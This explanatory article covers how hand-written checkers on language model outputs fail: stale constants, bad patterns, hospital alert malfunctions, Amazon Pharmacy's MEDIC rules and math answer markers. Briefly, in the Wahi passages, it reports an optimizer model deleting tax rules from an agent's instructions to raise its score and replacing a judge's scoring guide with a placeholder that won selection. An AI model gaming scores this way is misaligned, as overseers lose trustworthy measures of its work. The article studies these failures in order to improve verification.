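# When hand-written checks on language models are themselves wrong

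## What a hand-written checker does and how it can be wrong

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do agents, which are systems that let a model take actions such as running a command or paying out money. A model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, so developers use checkers. A checker, also called a verification layer or a deterministic guardrail, is a program that people write or configure in advance to accept or reject what a model produces. "Deterministic" means that the same input always leads to the same verdict. Some checkers look for forbidden words. Others compare an answer with a key, run tests on code, look up a name in a database, or apply a company policy that someone has rewritten as logic.

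Hand-written checkers can be wrong because the people who write them forget cases, misread the rule they are trying to encode, or don't update a number when it goes out of date. Developers still often treat the checker as the part of the system they can trust.

A checker can screen the user's input before it reaches the model, or screen the model's reply afterward. If the model can act, a checker can also screen the actions it requests before they are carried out. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a page from the NeMo Guardrails software manual, covers all of these positions and lists input and output checks as the most common. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* covers much the same positions and adds a pause in which a person approves a sensitive action. A checker that errs at any of these points either lets a bad output through or blocks a good one.

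Developers also use checkers in training, where a program scores the model's attempts and the training procedure reinforces whatever scored well. An error here does slower damage, because the system under training adapts to it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case from automated contract review in which an agent's written instructions changed in response to such an error. The program that prepared the answer key labelled a clause as compliant whenever the clause's record lacked a particular string. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent pointed this out, but its answer was scored as a mistake because it disagreed with the key. An optimizer, a second model that rewrote the agent's instructions to raise the score, then deleted the tax rules from them.

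### A small refund checker

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about refunds, and a programmer wants to stop it from promising money that the shop does not owe. The shop refunds goods within 30 days of delivery. The chatbot normally mentions the date of the order, so the programmer writes this:

```
REFUND_DAYS = 30

check(answer, today):
    if not promises_refund(answer):
        return ACCEPT
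    bought = first date in answer, written DD/MM/YYYY
    if bought is missing:
        return ACCEPT
    if today - bought > REFUND_DAYS:
        return REJECT
    return ACCEPT
```

On 20 April the chatbot writes, "You bought the lamp on 02/03/2026 and can still have a refund." The checker finds the date, counts 49 days and correctly rejects the answer, so a human replies to the customer instead.

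In June the shop cuts the period to 14 days. Someone updates the policy page but not the first line of the program, so when the chatbot promises a refund on day 20, the checker accepts it. The 30 is now a stale fact, meaning a value, code or list in a checker that was once correct and no longer is. (Had the shop gone up to 60 days, the same line would have blocked correct answers.) A hospital alert failed in a similar way when the code for a drug changed. Text goes stale easily when it describes things that change. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, kept a ledger of 118 failures in a personal set of documents that AI agents edited every day. Stale statements made up 48 of them, though 35 of those came from one day of auditing. These were documents rather than checkers, but people pay no more attention to a constant in a program than to a sentence in a manual.

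The line that looks for a date has a different weakness. If the chatbot writes "2 March 2026", the pattern matches nothing, `bought` is missing, and the checker accepts the answer without comparing anything. One test with the date in words would have exposed this. Similar patterns in real systems can miss what they should catch or flag what they shouldn't. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a program that blocked a command for erasing unsaved work in git, a tool that tracks versions of files. It missed the command when an agent put an extra option in the middle, and it blocked a harmless edit that quoted the forbidden words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grading program that marked "96.12" wrong because the answer key had "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the same benchmark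 rose from 42% to 95%.

The specification, which is the exact statement of what a checker should enforce, can also be wrong. Suppose the shop counts the refund period from delivery, but the programmer counted it from purchase. A customer who bought a lamp on 1 March and received it on 20 March asks for a refund on 2 April. Thirteen days have passed since delivery, so the chatbot is right to promise one, under the old limit or the new. The checker counts 32 days and rejects the answer. The code does what the programmer intended, but it enforces a rule that the shop does not have. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) makes the general point that even perfect enforcement cannot establish that anyone chose the right policy. Professional evaluators make this mistake too. According to Anthropic, the evaluation group METR found tasks in its own benchmark that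 asked an agent to reach a stated score, while the grading program required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instruction lost marks.

A fourth source of error is `promises_refund`. The rest of the program works on dates and yes-or-no values, so this function has to turn the chatbot's sentence into a yes or a no. Translating ordinary language into logic that a program can reason with is called formalization. If the programmer implements the function as a search for the word "refund", it returns no for "we'll put the money back on your card", and the checker accepts the sentence without examining it further. A language model would handle paraphrases better, but it might return a plain yes for "you can have a refund if the lamp arrived broken". Either mistake can make the checker's verdict wrong even when the rest of the code is correct, because that code receives a value that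 misrepresents what the chatbot wrote.

Stronger logic does not prevent errors in reading the input. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, discuss a Sudoku system in which a neural network reads images of handwritten-style digits and a logic program fills in the grid. The logic program always satisfies every constraint, given the digits it receives. The remaining errors come from misread digits, which can lead the program to solve a different puzzle correctly.

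Two of the shop's faults lead to the same line of code, which accepts an answer when the program finds no date. This is a silent failure, a fault that raises no error and so looks like normal operation. When a checker cannot do its job, developers often choose to have the program accept the answer. In October 2025, the documentation for an OpenAI guardrails library gave this as the default. If a guardrail failed to run, the system carried on as though the guardrail had found nothing. The documentation called this mode "fail-safe", and developers who wanted an error instead had to switch on a stricter mode.

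### Counting the errors

A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong output, and a false rejection when it refuses a right one. If 900 of 1,000 chatbot answers are right, and the checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, it makes 45 false rejections and 40 false acceptances.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 855 | 45 | 900 |
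| Wrong answers | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are right, here 855 of 895, or 95.5%. Recall is the share of right outputs that the checker accepts, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The checker reduces the share of wrong answers among those that reach customers from 10% to 4.5% (40 of 895), but it also blocks 45 right answers.

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the checker returns a verdict. Suppose the date pattern recognizes the date in only half of the answers, equally often for right and wrong ones, and the rest go to customers unchecked. Then roughly 948 answers reach customers, and 70 of them (7.4%) are wrong. The log shows nothing unusual because the program records "accept" both for answers it approved and for answers it could not read.

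If the checker stops rejecting anything, wrong answers go back to 10% without triggering an alert. Recall rises to 100%, and complaints about blocked answers stop. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes such a failure in a personal-assistant system that ran around the clock. The program that ran the system's checks looked for their code in one field of a file, but 67 of the checks had their code in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran an empty string in place of each of those checks, and all 67 passed.

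The overall acceptance rate is little help in spotting these errors either. In the table the checker accepts 89.5% of answers, almost exactly the true 90%, because the 40 wrong answers it accepts nearly offset the 45 right ones it rejects. If the chatbot got worse and only half its answers were right, the same checker would accept 475 right answers and 200 wrong ones. Reading its acceptance rate as the chatbot's score would then give 67.5% instead of 50%. A checker that accepted everything would give 100% however many answers were right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works out this bias for language models that grade answers.

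Some false verdicts are unavoidable. Amer and colleagues note that a checker can avoid false acceptances by blocking everything, or false rejections by passing everything. For a model that can produce any string of text, they prove that a program can avoid both if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can settle, for every possible output, whether it breaks the policy. If such an algorithm exists, the checker can run it, and an error-free checker would itself be such an algorithm. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement of arithmetic is true or what an arbitrary piece of code will do when it runs, so any checker for those policies errs on infinitely many outputs. The theorem sets no lower limit on how often it errs in ordinary use. Comparing a date with a limit is decidable, so the shop's outdated 30 was an avoidable error.

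### Why developers prefer programs to model judges

A developer might instead drop the program and ask another language model whether the answer is acceptable. This model judge can read a date in any form and assess things that no pattern captures, such as tone or the quality of an argument, but it consistently accepts too many answers.

Wahi describes software that allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would crash under sustained load. A human expert rated its robustness 1 out of 5, but the model judge gave it 4 and praised the naming. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The most common error for every model was accepting an unfinished task as a success, which made up two-thirds of all mistakes. Leniency can also come from the judge's instructions. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge given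 sample verdicts that were mostly acceptances passed 86% of the answers on one set of questions, 29.5 points more than human raters did. Samples skewed equally far toward rejection moved the judge by no more than 1.5 points.

A judge's verdicts are not steady either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that one of its stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places. Polling several judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. In juries made up of copies of one model, the estimated correlation between votes was as high as 0.97.

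The refund checker has none of these problems. It does the same subtraction however confident the chatbot sounds, and a manager who doubts a verdict can read the ten lines of code behind it. It also takes very little computing to run. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built a checker for shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to operate a computer. It took a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command and stopped 95.8% of the invalid ones, but it also refused 10% of the valid ones. Two of its tests, whether the command is well formed and whether the program it names exists, caught half of the errors and refused no valid command in the benchmark. The lack of false refusals is more impressive than the share of errors caught, which is partly due to the benchmark's design, because those two kinds of error made up exactly half of the invalid commands.

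Checking before an action matters most where a mistake leaves no trace. Althoubi also tested edits that name a line number. After the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of them damaged it without an error message. A program that refused every edit it could not match clearly to the surrounding text reduced this silent damage to one case in 8,320 trials. On a set of disturbed files, it applied only about half of the edits, while a looser method applied 98%. For many uses that is a good trade, since an agent can retry a refused edit.

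Kong and colleagues say the case for a hand-written checker is strongest when someone can state the constraints exactly, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and a violation has serious consequences. They cite a neural network that solved 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles like those in its training data but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in. A checker for finished grids works equally well on both kinds, and it tests each particular grid, whereas an accuracy figure is only an average. Checking a refund period fits these conditions fairly well, but checking whether a chatbot was polite does not.

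Even where the conditions hold, Afoud and Wu (2026) warn in *VReAct* that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness". In their small pilot with a question-answering agent, programmed checks accounted for eight of the nine corrections and a model judge for the other. In that case, the agent had submitted an unfilled placeholder as its answer, and all seven programmed checks on answers had missed it. A check for this error, written afterwards, took three lines.

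Wahi turns the preference for programs into a rule of precedence. In this system one model proposes a change *p* to an agent's instructions, mechanical checks examine it, and a model judge reviews it. The change goes ahead only if

M(*p*) ∧ T(*p*) = 1,

where M is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the judge approves, and ∧ means "and". If M is 0, the judge's opinion makes no difference. A mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval, and never the reverse. The system then measures the agent again and undoes the change if its pass rate has dropped. Wahi's records support the low opinion of judges: of 13 rejections and reversals over some fifty rounds, six were changes that the judge had approved and that made the agent measurably worse, in one case taking it from 88.9% to 33.3%.

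But if the refund checker takes the place of M, the 40 wrong answers it accepts still go to the judge, which may catch some. The judge cannot restore the 45 right answers that the checker rejects, even if it reads the shop's current policy and sees that the customer is within 14 days of delivery. The rule guards against a lenient judge by making the checker's rejections final, including those that are wrong because the programmer counted from the purchase date instead of the delivery date.

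Wahi had a mild version of this problem. The written guidance for the models allowed up to three new examples per change, but the mechanical check, in a different file, rejected anything above one, so a model could follow its guidance exactly and still fail. Both recorded rejections for too many examples fit this pattern, and each led only to another attempt.

An earlier prototype went wrong in the other direction. The optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge, with nothing to grade against, returned prose without any scores. When the program that read the scores found none, it filled in 3 out of 5 for everything by default. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selection program promoted the placeholder as the best candidate. The mistake went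 unnoticed until a person audited the result.

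## Hospital alerts that silently stopped firing

Hospitals were using hand-written checkers long before chatbots existed. Their rules check what doctors and nurses order rather than what a language model writes, but they use dates, limits and lists of codes, as the refund checker does. Hospitals are a good place to study how such rules fail because they also log the alerts that each rule produces, often for years. Researchers can look up how a rule behaved on a given day in 2010 and work out when it broke.

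Hospitals call these alert rules clinical decision support. A rule typically runs when a clinician opens a patient's electronic record or enters an order, and it displays an alert if a drug looks dangerous or the patient seems to need a test. If no alert appears, the rule has in effect accepted the plan, so a missing alert that should have appeared is a false acceptance. An unwarranted alert is a false rejection, which clinicians can dismiss with a few clicks, but people who see too many of them start to ignore the useful alerts.

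### A drug code that changed

In February 2013, Adam Wright, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, was demonstrating the hospital's record system, using an alert about amiodarone as an example. Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but commonly makes the thyroid underactive. The alert was meant to prompt a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. Several of the invented patients in the demonstration met both conditions, but no alert appeared.

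Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault to November 2009, when the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, which kept checking for 40. Staff corrected the rule the day after the demonstration, more than three years after the code changed.

Nobody noticed the fault for so long partly because the number of alerts fell slowly. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the rule still worked for them. It failed only for patients who started the drug after the change, and they weren't due for an alert until they had taken it for a year, so the fault had no effect for the first twelve months. After that, the number of alerts fell as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced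 them.

To estimate how many alerts had gone missing, the researchers fitted a linear model to the days outside the faulty period. In simplified form,

expected alerts on day *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *w*,

where *w* is 1 at weekends and 0 otherwise. The *b* term allows for the gradual growth in alerts over the years, and the *c* term for the much smaller number at weekends. Over the faulty period the model predicted 33,293 alerts. The rule produced 23,519, which leaves 9,774 missing, or 29%. Since the first year had no shortfall, the loss over the remaining 27 months must have been closer to 40%.

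These are counts of alerts, not patients. The same alert can appear many times for one person, and a doctor may order the test without a prompt. The researchers did not measure whether anyone was harmed. Still, the reminder had a purpose. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* (2026) found that 17.3% of 1,306 patients who started long-term amiodarone had no thyroid test on record during 18 months of follow-up. About a quarter of those tested developed a thyroid disorder.

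### Two clauses that nobody meant to add

After the demonstration, Wright's team plotted the daily number of alerts from all 201 active rules and looked for unusual patterns. A rule about lead tests for two-year-olds stood out. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children, and this rule prompted a test for any child between 23 and 29 months old who had no result from the previous six months. Its alerts fell abruptly in 2009, stopped, and came back in 2011. The matching rules for children aged one, three and four kept firing as usual.

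The hospital's records did not explain the gap. Engineers were supposed to enter every rule change in a separate database, but it listed no changes to this rule since 2006. The record system also kept an automatic log that few people knew about. This log listed edits at about the right times, but a logging bug made it impossible to reconstruct them. The researchers then had old backup tapes restored and read the versions of the rule from before and after it failed.

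Someone had added two clauses to the rule, one about the patient's gender and one about smoking. Each clause needed a list of values to match, such as "female" or "current smoker", but both lists were empty. The system treated a clause with no values as false for every patient. Since the rule fired only when all its clauses were true, it could no longer fire for anyone. The linear model estimated that 176,708 alerts were lost over 850 days, about 208 a day. Far fewer children were affected, because the system regenerated the alert whenever a new user opened the chart or someone changed it.

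Later someone removed the two clauses, again without recording it, and the alerts resumed. Wright and his coauthors never found out why anyone had added them. Their best guess is that an engineer meant to edit a different rule and picked this one by mistake. If so, the engineer would have tested the intended rule. The hospital had no regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change to confirm that everything else still works).

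Two other faults at the hospital were easy to notice. In one, programmers tidied up how the alert software handled its variables, which should not have affected users. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy then filled with reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Across the system, rules produced 1.24 million alerts, compared with the model's forecast of about 381,000. Users complained immediately, and staff fixed the problem within days.

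The other noisy fault was in a rule that recommended an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. The rule got its list of antiplatelet drugs from a separate service. After a server restart, the service returned an empty list, so no patient appeared to be taking one. The rule fired 94,343 times in 19 days instead of the expected 24,751. Users reported this almost at once too, although staff needed weeks to find the cause.

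To see whether other hospitals had similar trouble, the Wright team surveyed a mailing list of chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical computing. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields were the most common causes, with 18 mentions each. The sample was small and unrepresentative, as the researchers acknowledge, and people with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer.

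But the survey probably also missed many malfunctions. Twenty-four of the 29 officers had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reviewing reports on how their alerts performed. Users seldom complain about alerts that never appear, so a hospital that relies on complaints will mostly hear about alerts that shouldn't be there. None of the officers was totally confident that their hospital would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later collected cases from several organizations and found the same patterns across different record systems, including changed codes and faults that appeared during upgrades.

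### A nasal spray on a list of quit-smoking drugs

The amiodarone rule broke because it named a single code. A rule can instead name the ingredient and take the codes from the drug database, so that new products join the list without anyone having to edit it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which rules left out or mishandled the way a patient takes a drug, and the first shows how naming the ingredient can fail.

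Varenicline pills help people stop smoking. One healthcare organization had an alert for smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit, and its list of those drugs included any product containing varenicline. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, it joined the list automatically. The alert then did not fire for smokers who used the spray for dry eyes, because the spray counted as a drug to help them quit.

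One of the researchers found the fault by chance when he saw an advertisement for the spray on Facebook and thought to check his organization's lists. No complaint or test had exposed it. The list had been correct until the new product came out, when the feature meant to keep it current introduced the error.

In similar cases, several organizations had rules that recommended a beta-blocker for certain heart patients, but their lists of beta-blockers included timolol, which patients can take as eye drops for glaucoma. The rules therefore never fired for heart patients whose only beta-blocker was the drops. Transplant patients who take cyclosporine to prevent rejection need regular blood tests, but an alert for those tests also fired for patients using cyclosporine eye drops, which don't require them. A tool for recruiting older people on several blood-pressure drugs picked up patients who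 were using minoxidil for hair loss.

The researchers advise engineers to consider limiting a rule to forms of a drug that act on the whole body, even if no other form exists yet. They also suggest searching existing lists for drugs that appear in both kinds of form, since such lists are often wrong. But a blanket rule about routes can also cause harm, so someone has to decide drug by drug. One organization's alert for duplicate treatments ignored any two drugs taken by different routes. That makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal pill, but it also meant that the alert didn't fire when a patient was prescribed both an oral and an injected blood thinner, which is likely to be a mistake.

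A faulty list can cause missing alerts or unnecessary ones, depending on how the rule uses it. An alert appeared only if amiodarone's code matched, so a failed match meant no alert. A match on the quit-smoking list prevented an alert, so when that match failed, the alert appeared unnecessarily.

| | A drug is missing from the list | A drug is wrongly on the list |
|---|---|---|
| A match triggers the alert | Silence (amiodarone's new code) | Unneeded alerts (cyclosporine eye drops) |
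| A match suppresses the alert | Unneeded alerts (the empty antiplatelet list) | Silence (varenicline spray, timolol drops) |

An engineer who adds too many drugs to a list that triggers alerts will soon hear from annoyed doctors, but adding too many to a list that suppresses alerts may go unnoticed for years.

### Finding faults that nobody reports

Looking at charts, as the Boston team did, also uncovered malfunctioning alerts at a hospital in Oregon. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of data on 226 alerts there. One reviewer looked at each alert's history and picked out 21 that seemed odd. Four turned out to be malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and the team could not determine whether the other nine were malfunctions. Neither the hospital's analysts nor its users had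 noticed any of the four confirmed malfunctions.

One of these alerts reminded staff to give a flu vaccine before a patient went home. Analysts switched it off after each flu season and twice forgot to switch it back on. The reviewer noticed because the usual winter peaks in alerts were missing. Another alert checked that cancer patients had a recent height measurement, which doctors need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It was tied to a department that was no longer active in the record system, and the number of alerts dropped to zero.

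A third alert depended on a dummy entry for the blood thinner enoxaparin. Doctors who searched for the drug found the dummy, which triggered the alert and sent them to the right order form. Pharmacy staff later replaced the dummy in the drug list with the real entry. The alert's rule did not include the real entry, so the alert nearly stopped, firing only occasionally for doctors who had saved the dummy as a favorite. In the fourth case, an alert fired at least twice as often after an edit that should have made it rarer, and nobody could explain why.

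Checking hundreds of charts by eye takes time, so Kassakian's team also tried control charts, a method from manufacturing that flags counts outside their normal range. For counts of this kind, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. If an alert fires 100 times in a typical month, the standard deviation is about 10, and the usual limits, three standard deviations above and below the average, are 70 and 130. The researchers also flagged subtler patterns, such as eight consecutive points on the same side of the average.

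The method suited 154 of the 226 alerts, since the rest lacked a stable enough history. It flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious alerts to which it applied, along with 44 that the reviewer had considered normal. Kassakian and colleagues report this as a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%. Both figures are based on the reviewer's opinion of the charts rather than on confirmed faults. The 95% therefore shows that the arithmetic usually flags what a person looking at the same data would find suspicious, not that control charts catch 95% of malfunctions.

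A slow decline is harder to detect than a sudden stop. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tried six statistical methods on four alerts with known faults. Five detected the lead-test fault, in which the count had collapsed. The sixth, E-Divisive with Median, was the only one they report as detecting the amiodarone fault, in which the count fell slowly. A hospital that chose a method by testing it on abrupt failures could easily have picked one that would miss the amiodarone fault.

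Charts can also miss a rule that has been wrong since someone wrote it, because its alert count may be steady. The comments that clinicians type when they dismiss an alert can help reveal these errors. Few people had been reading those comments until a student researcher in Boston noticed how angry some of them were.

Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Cranky comments* (2019), took the 120 rules that had attracted at least ten comments and checked up to 50 comments for each against patients' records. They classed 62 of the rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement, together 27% of the 282 rules that had fired during the study. A single alert that contradicted a rule's stated logic was enough for the rule to count as broken. But the researchers did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, so the true share may be higher.

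The comments often pointed to the cause. One alert warned of low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin, and doctors objected that the potassium was normal. The alert was firing whenever the laboratory entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a spoiled blood sample) instead of a number. Correcting this cut the alerts from 977 a week to 474. One doctor replied "you are stupid" to another alert, which recommended beta-blockers for patients already taking the beta-blocker carvedilol. The drug database had filed carvedilol under a different class.

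Rude comments from clinicians helped identify faulty rules. When the researchers ranked rules by how often clinicians commented on them, only eight of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance. Ranking by the share of comments that contained words or punctuation from a list of "cranky" expressions raised this to 16. Using a statistical classifier trained on hand-labeled comments raised it to 17, which hardly justified the extra work. The hospital now emails its rule engineers all the comments from the previous 24 hours each day and highlights the cranky ones.

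Comments are a good way to find false rejections, including those present from the start, but nobody can comment on an alert that doesn't appear, so comments would not have helped the two-year-olds in Boston. To find missing alerts, a hospital needs to check patients' charts or test each rule with invented patients who should trigger it.

An alert's chart can also look odd when nobody has introduced an error into its rule. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupt clinicians at the Mayo Clinic. Dismissals of one alert, which warned that a patient lacked the right isolation precautions for an infection, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it, but the hospital had stopped requiring masks for everyone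 at around that time.

In the Mayo data, eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all dismissals. Clinicians dismissed those eleven about 95% of the time, and the others 75% of the time on average. If clinicians in Boston behaved at all similarly, most of the 176,708 missing lead alerts would not have resulted directly in a test.

Malfunctions may also be rarer than the Boston figures suggest. Zhao, Wang and Afra (2025), in *A two-phase framework leveraging user feedback and systemic validation*, monitored a commercial system in 14 Canadian hospitals and other acute care facilities for two years. They combined user reports with systematic checks of the data and rules, and found seven types of malfunction but an overall rate below 2%. The rate rose when facilities installed or upgraded their record systems. Their result is compatible with Aaron's 27%, because that figure includes every rule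 that produced even one wrong alert. A hospital could have faults in a quarter of its rules and still get very few wrong alerts. In Oregon, the four confirmed malfunctions were 1.8% of the alerts over five years, though the nine unsettled cases could raise that to nearly 6%.

### Rules around a language model at Amazon Pharmacy

Amazon Pharmacy has applied rules like these to the output of a language model. When a prescription arrives, a technician rewrites the doctor's instructions in plain language, and a pharmacist checks the result before the medicine goes out. A small mistake can be fatal, such as a label that tells a patient to take methotrexate capsules once a day instead of once a week.

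*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called MEDIC that gives pharmacy technicians suggested wording for medication instructions. First, hundreds of hand-written patterns expand abbreviations and tidy up the doctor's text. A small language model then picks out the parts of the instruction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. Finally, a program puts those parts in a standard order and fills in any missing ones from a drug catalog.

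Five rules can stop the suggestion from appearing. MEDIC withholds it if any part the model extracted conflicts with the catalog, for example if the model reads "apply" for a tablet that the catalog says to "take". MEDIC also withholds it if the model finds two values for the same part, if a dose has no verb and the drug needs one, if the frequency is missing, or if a tablet or capsule has no dose. The technician then writes the instruction without MEDIC's help.

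In a test on 1,200 prescriptions, MEDIC's rules blocked about 20% of suggestions. Amazon rounded that figure to the nearest multiple of 20% for confidentiality, so the real share could be from 10% to 30%. The researchers compared MEDIC with a language model trained on 1.5 million past instructions, which wrote the whole text itself without any rules to block its suggestions. Reviewers counted the suggestions that would have caused a near-miss, an error the pharmacy catches before the medicine reaches the patient. The unrestricted model produced 1.51 times as many of these as MEDIC.

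MEDIC's advantage came entirely from withholding suggestions in hard cases. Where its rules let a suggestion through, the unrestricted model had only 0.58 times as many near-misses as MEDIC. The unrestricted model did worse overall because it also made suggestions for the prescriptions where MEDIC made none, and its confidence scores were not a useful sign that it was doing poorly on them. The comparison somewhat overstates MEDIC's advantage because it counts a withheld suggestion as no error, although a technician who then writes the instruction unaided may still make one.

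A trial in the working pharmacy addresses that concern because it covered the whole process. After MEDIC replaced an older system that mixed rules and machine learning, near-misses involving instructions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). Technicians accepted suggestions more often and edited them less. The trial compared results before and after the switch, so other changes at the pharmacy could have contributed, and it tested the new model and its rules together. It also counted only the errors that pharmacists caught. If pharmacists had begun to read MEDIC's neat suggestions less carefully, the number of near-misses would have fallen even if there were just as many errors.

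Later research favors keeping people in the process. According to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), Ong and colleagues found that a physician and a language model together detected more medication errors than either did alone. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026) considers narrow tasks, such as screening instructions for errors, more practical than having a model reason about drug safety on its own, partly because the results can be checked against structured reference data.

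That argument depends on the reference data being right. MEDIC's catalog draws on two public databases and Amazon's own records and updates daily, which should make a stale code like amiodarone's much less likely, but it is incomplete. In a test on 795 past errors, a second MEDIC function that compares the technician's text with the doctor's caught 95.1%. It did worse on errors in the verb or the form of the drug, mainly because the catalog lacked some of the information.

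A wrong catalog entry would cause more trouble than a missing one. If the doctor's text gives the correct route and the catalog has the wrong one, MEDIC blocks a good suggestion. If the doctor leaves the route out, MEDIC inserts the wrong one from the catalog. Checking the result against the same catalog cannot reveal the error, so the pharmacist has to catch it.

Pais and colleagues did set up a way to find such mistakes. When a technician rejected or heavily edited a suggestion, or an accepted suggestion led to a near-miss, the case went to specialists who could correct the catalog. This is more organized than reading cranky comments, but it also misses cases where the system wrongly produces nothing. A prescription enters the queue only if MEDIC has made a suggestion, so the specialists don't see cases where a rule wrongly blocked one.

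## Programs that mark mathematics answers

Mathematics seems to suit a hand-written checker better than pharmacy does. Most problems have one right answer, which the person who sets the problem can work out in advance. The program only has to decide whether the model's answer equals the one in the key. But the same number can be written in many ways, all of which the program has to recognize, and answer keys also contain mistakes.

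Suppose the key says `0.5` and a language model ends its working with `\boxed{\dfrac{1}{2}}`. This is LaTeX, the markup that mathematicians use to typeset formulas. Developers often tell a model to put its final answer in a box so that a program can find it. A typical marker then takes three steps:

1. It extracts the contents of the box, `\dfrac{1}{2}`.
2. It normalizes the text. For example, it deletes spaces and dollar signs, and replaces `\dfrac`, which prints a larger fraction, with the ordinary `\frac`.
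3. It compares the result with the key. A simple marker compares the characters, and would reject this answer because `\frac{1}{2}` and `0.5` look different. A better one converts both to numbers and checks that they are close, or uses algebra software to check that one minus the other is zero.

Developers use a marking program's verdicts to score models on benchmarks, where the score is the share of answers the program accepts. They can also use the verdicts as rewards in training, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Marking errors distort benchmark scores and, in training, can change what the model learns.

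### Rewriting answers without changing them

Finding a marker's errors normally requires someone to judge the disputed answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this with metamorphic testing, which means changing an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct verdict, then checking whether the actual verdict matches. Researchers usually apply the method to models, but Xin applied it to the markers. For example, adding a full stop to an answer from the key, such as `\frac{1}{2}`, or changing `\frac` to `\dfrac` doesn't change its value, so a marker that rejects the new version has made a false rejection. Adding 1 to a numerical answer makes it wrong, so a marker that accepts the result has made a false acceptance.

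Xin started with 4,990 answers, of which 2,990 came from existing collections of problems. Xin generated the other 2,000, mainly because sets and intervals were rare in the collections. Xin then applied 43 kinds of change to the answers and ran four open-source markers on the results, which produced 307,420 verdicts. Two of the markers were Hugging Face's Math-Verify library in different settings, the default, which reads LaTeX, and one that reads only plain expressions. The third marker tidies up the text and compares characters. The fourth tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then algebra.

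Xin scored each marker only on the kinds of change within its intended range, since a marker not designed to read sets is not faulty for rejecting one. The markers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers they were scored on. The number of test pairs varied from 22,953 to 31,266 because the markers have different ranges, although Xin describes the results as being on identical inputs. The text comparison scored highest partly because its score left out sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. Readers can use Xin's counts for the excluded kinds to score every marker on all 31,266 pairs.

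| Marker | Accepted, within its intended range | Accepted, of all 31,266 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

On the same inputs, the top two are level, and the gap between best and worst is slightly wider than the published 41 points. Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Xin notes that papers almost never report which setting they used, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference between two published scores comes from the marking.

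Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under Math-Verify's default setting. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one marking program accepted only about 94% of the answers in its own answer key, and had blamed the difficulty of reading LaTeX. Xin argues that much of the problem can be fixed easily by tidying the text of the answers.

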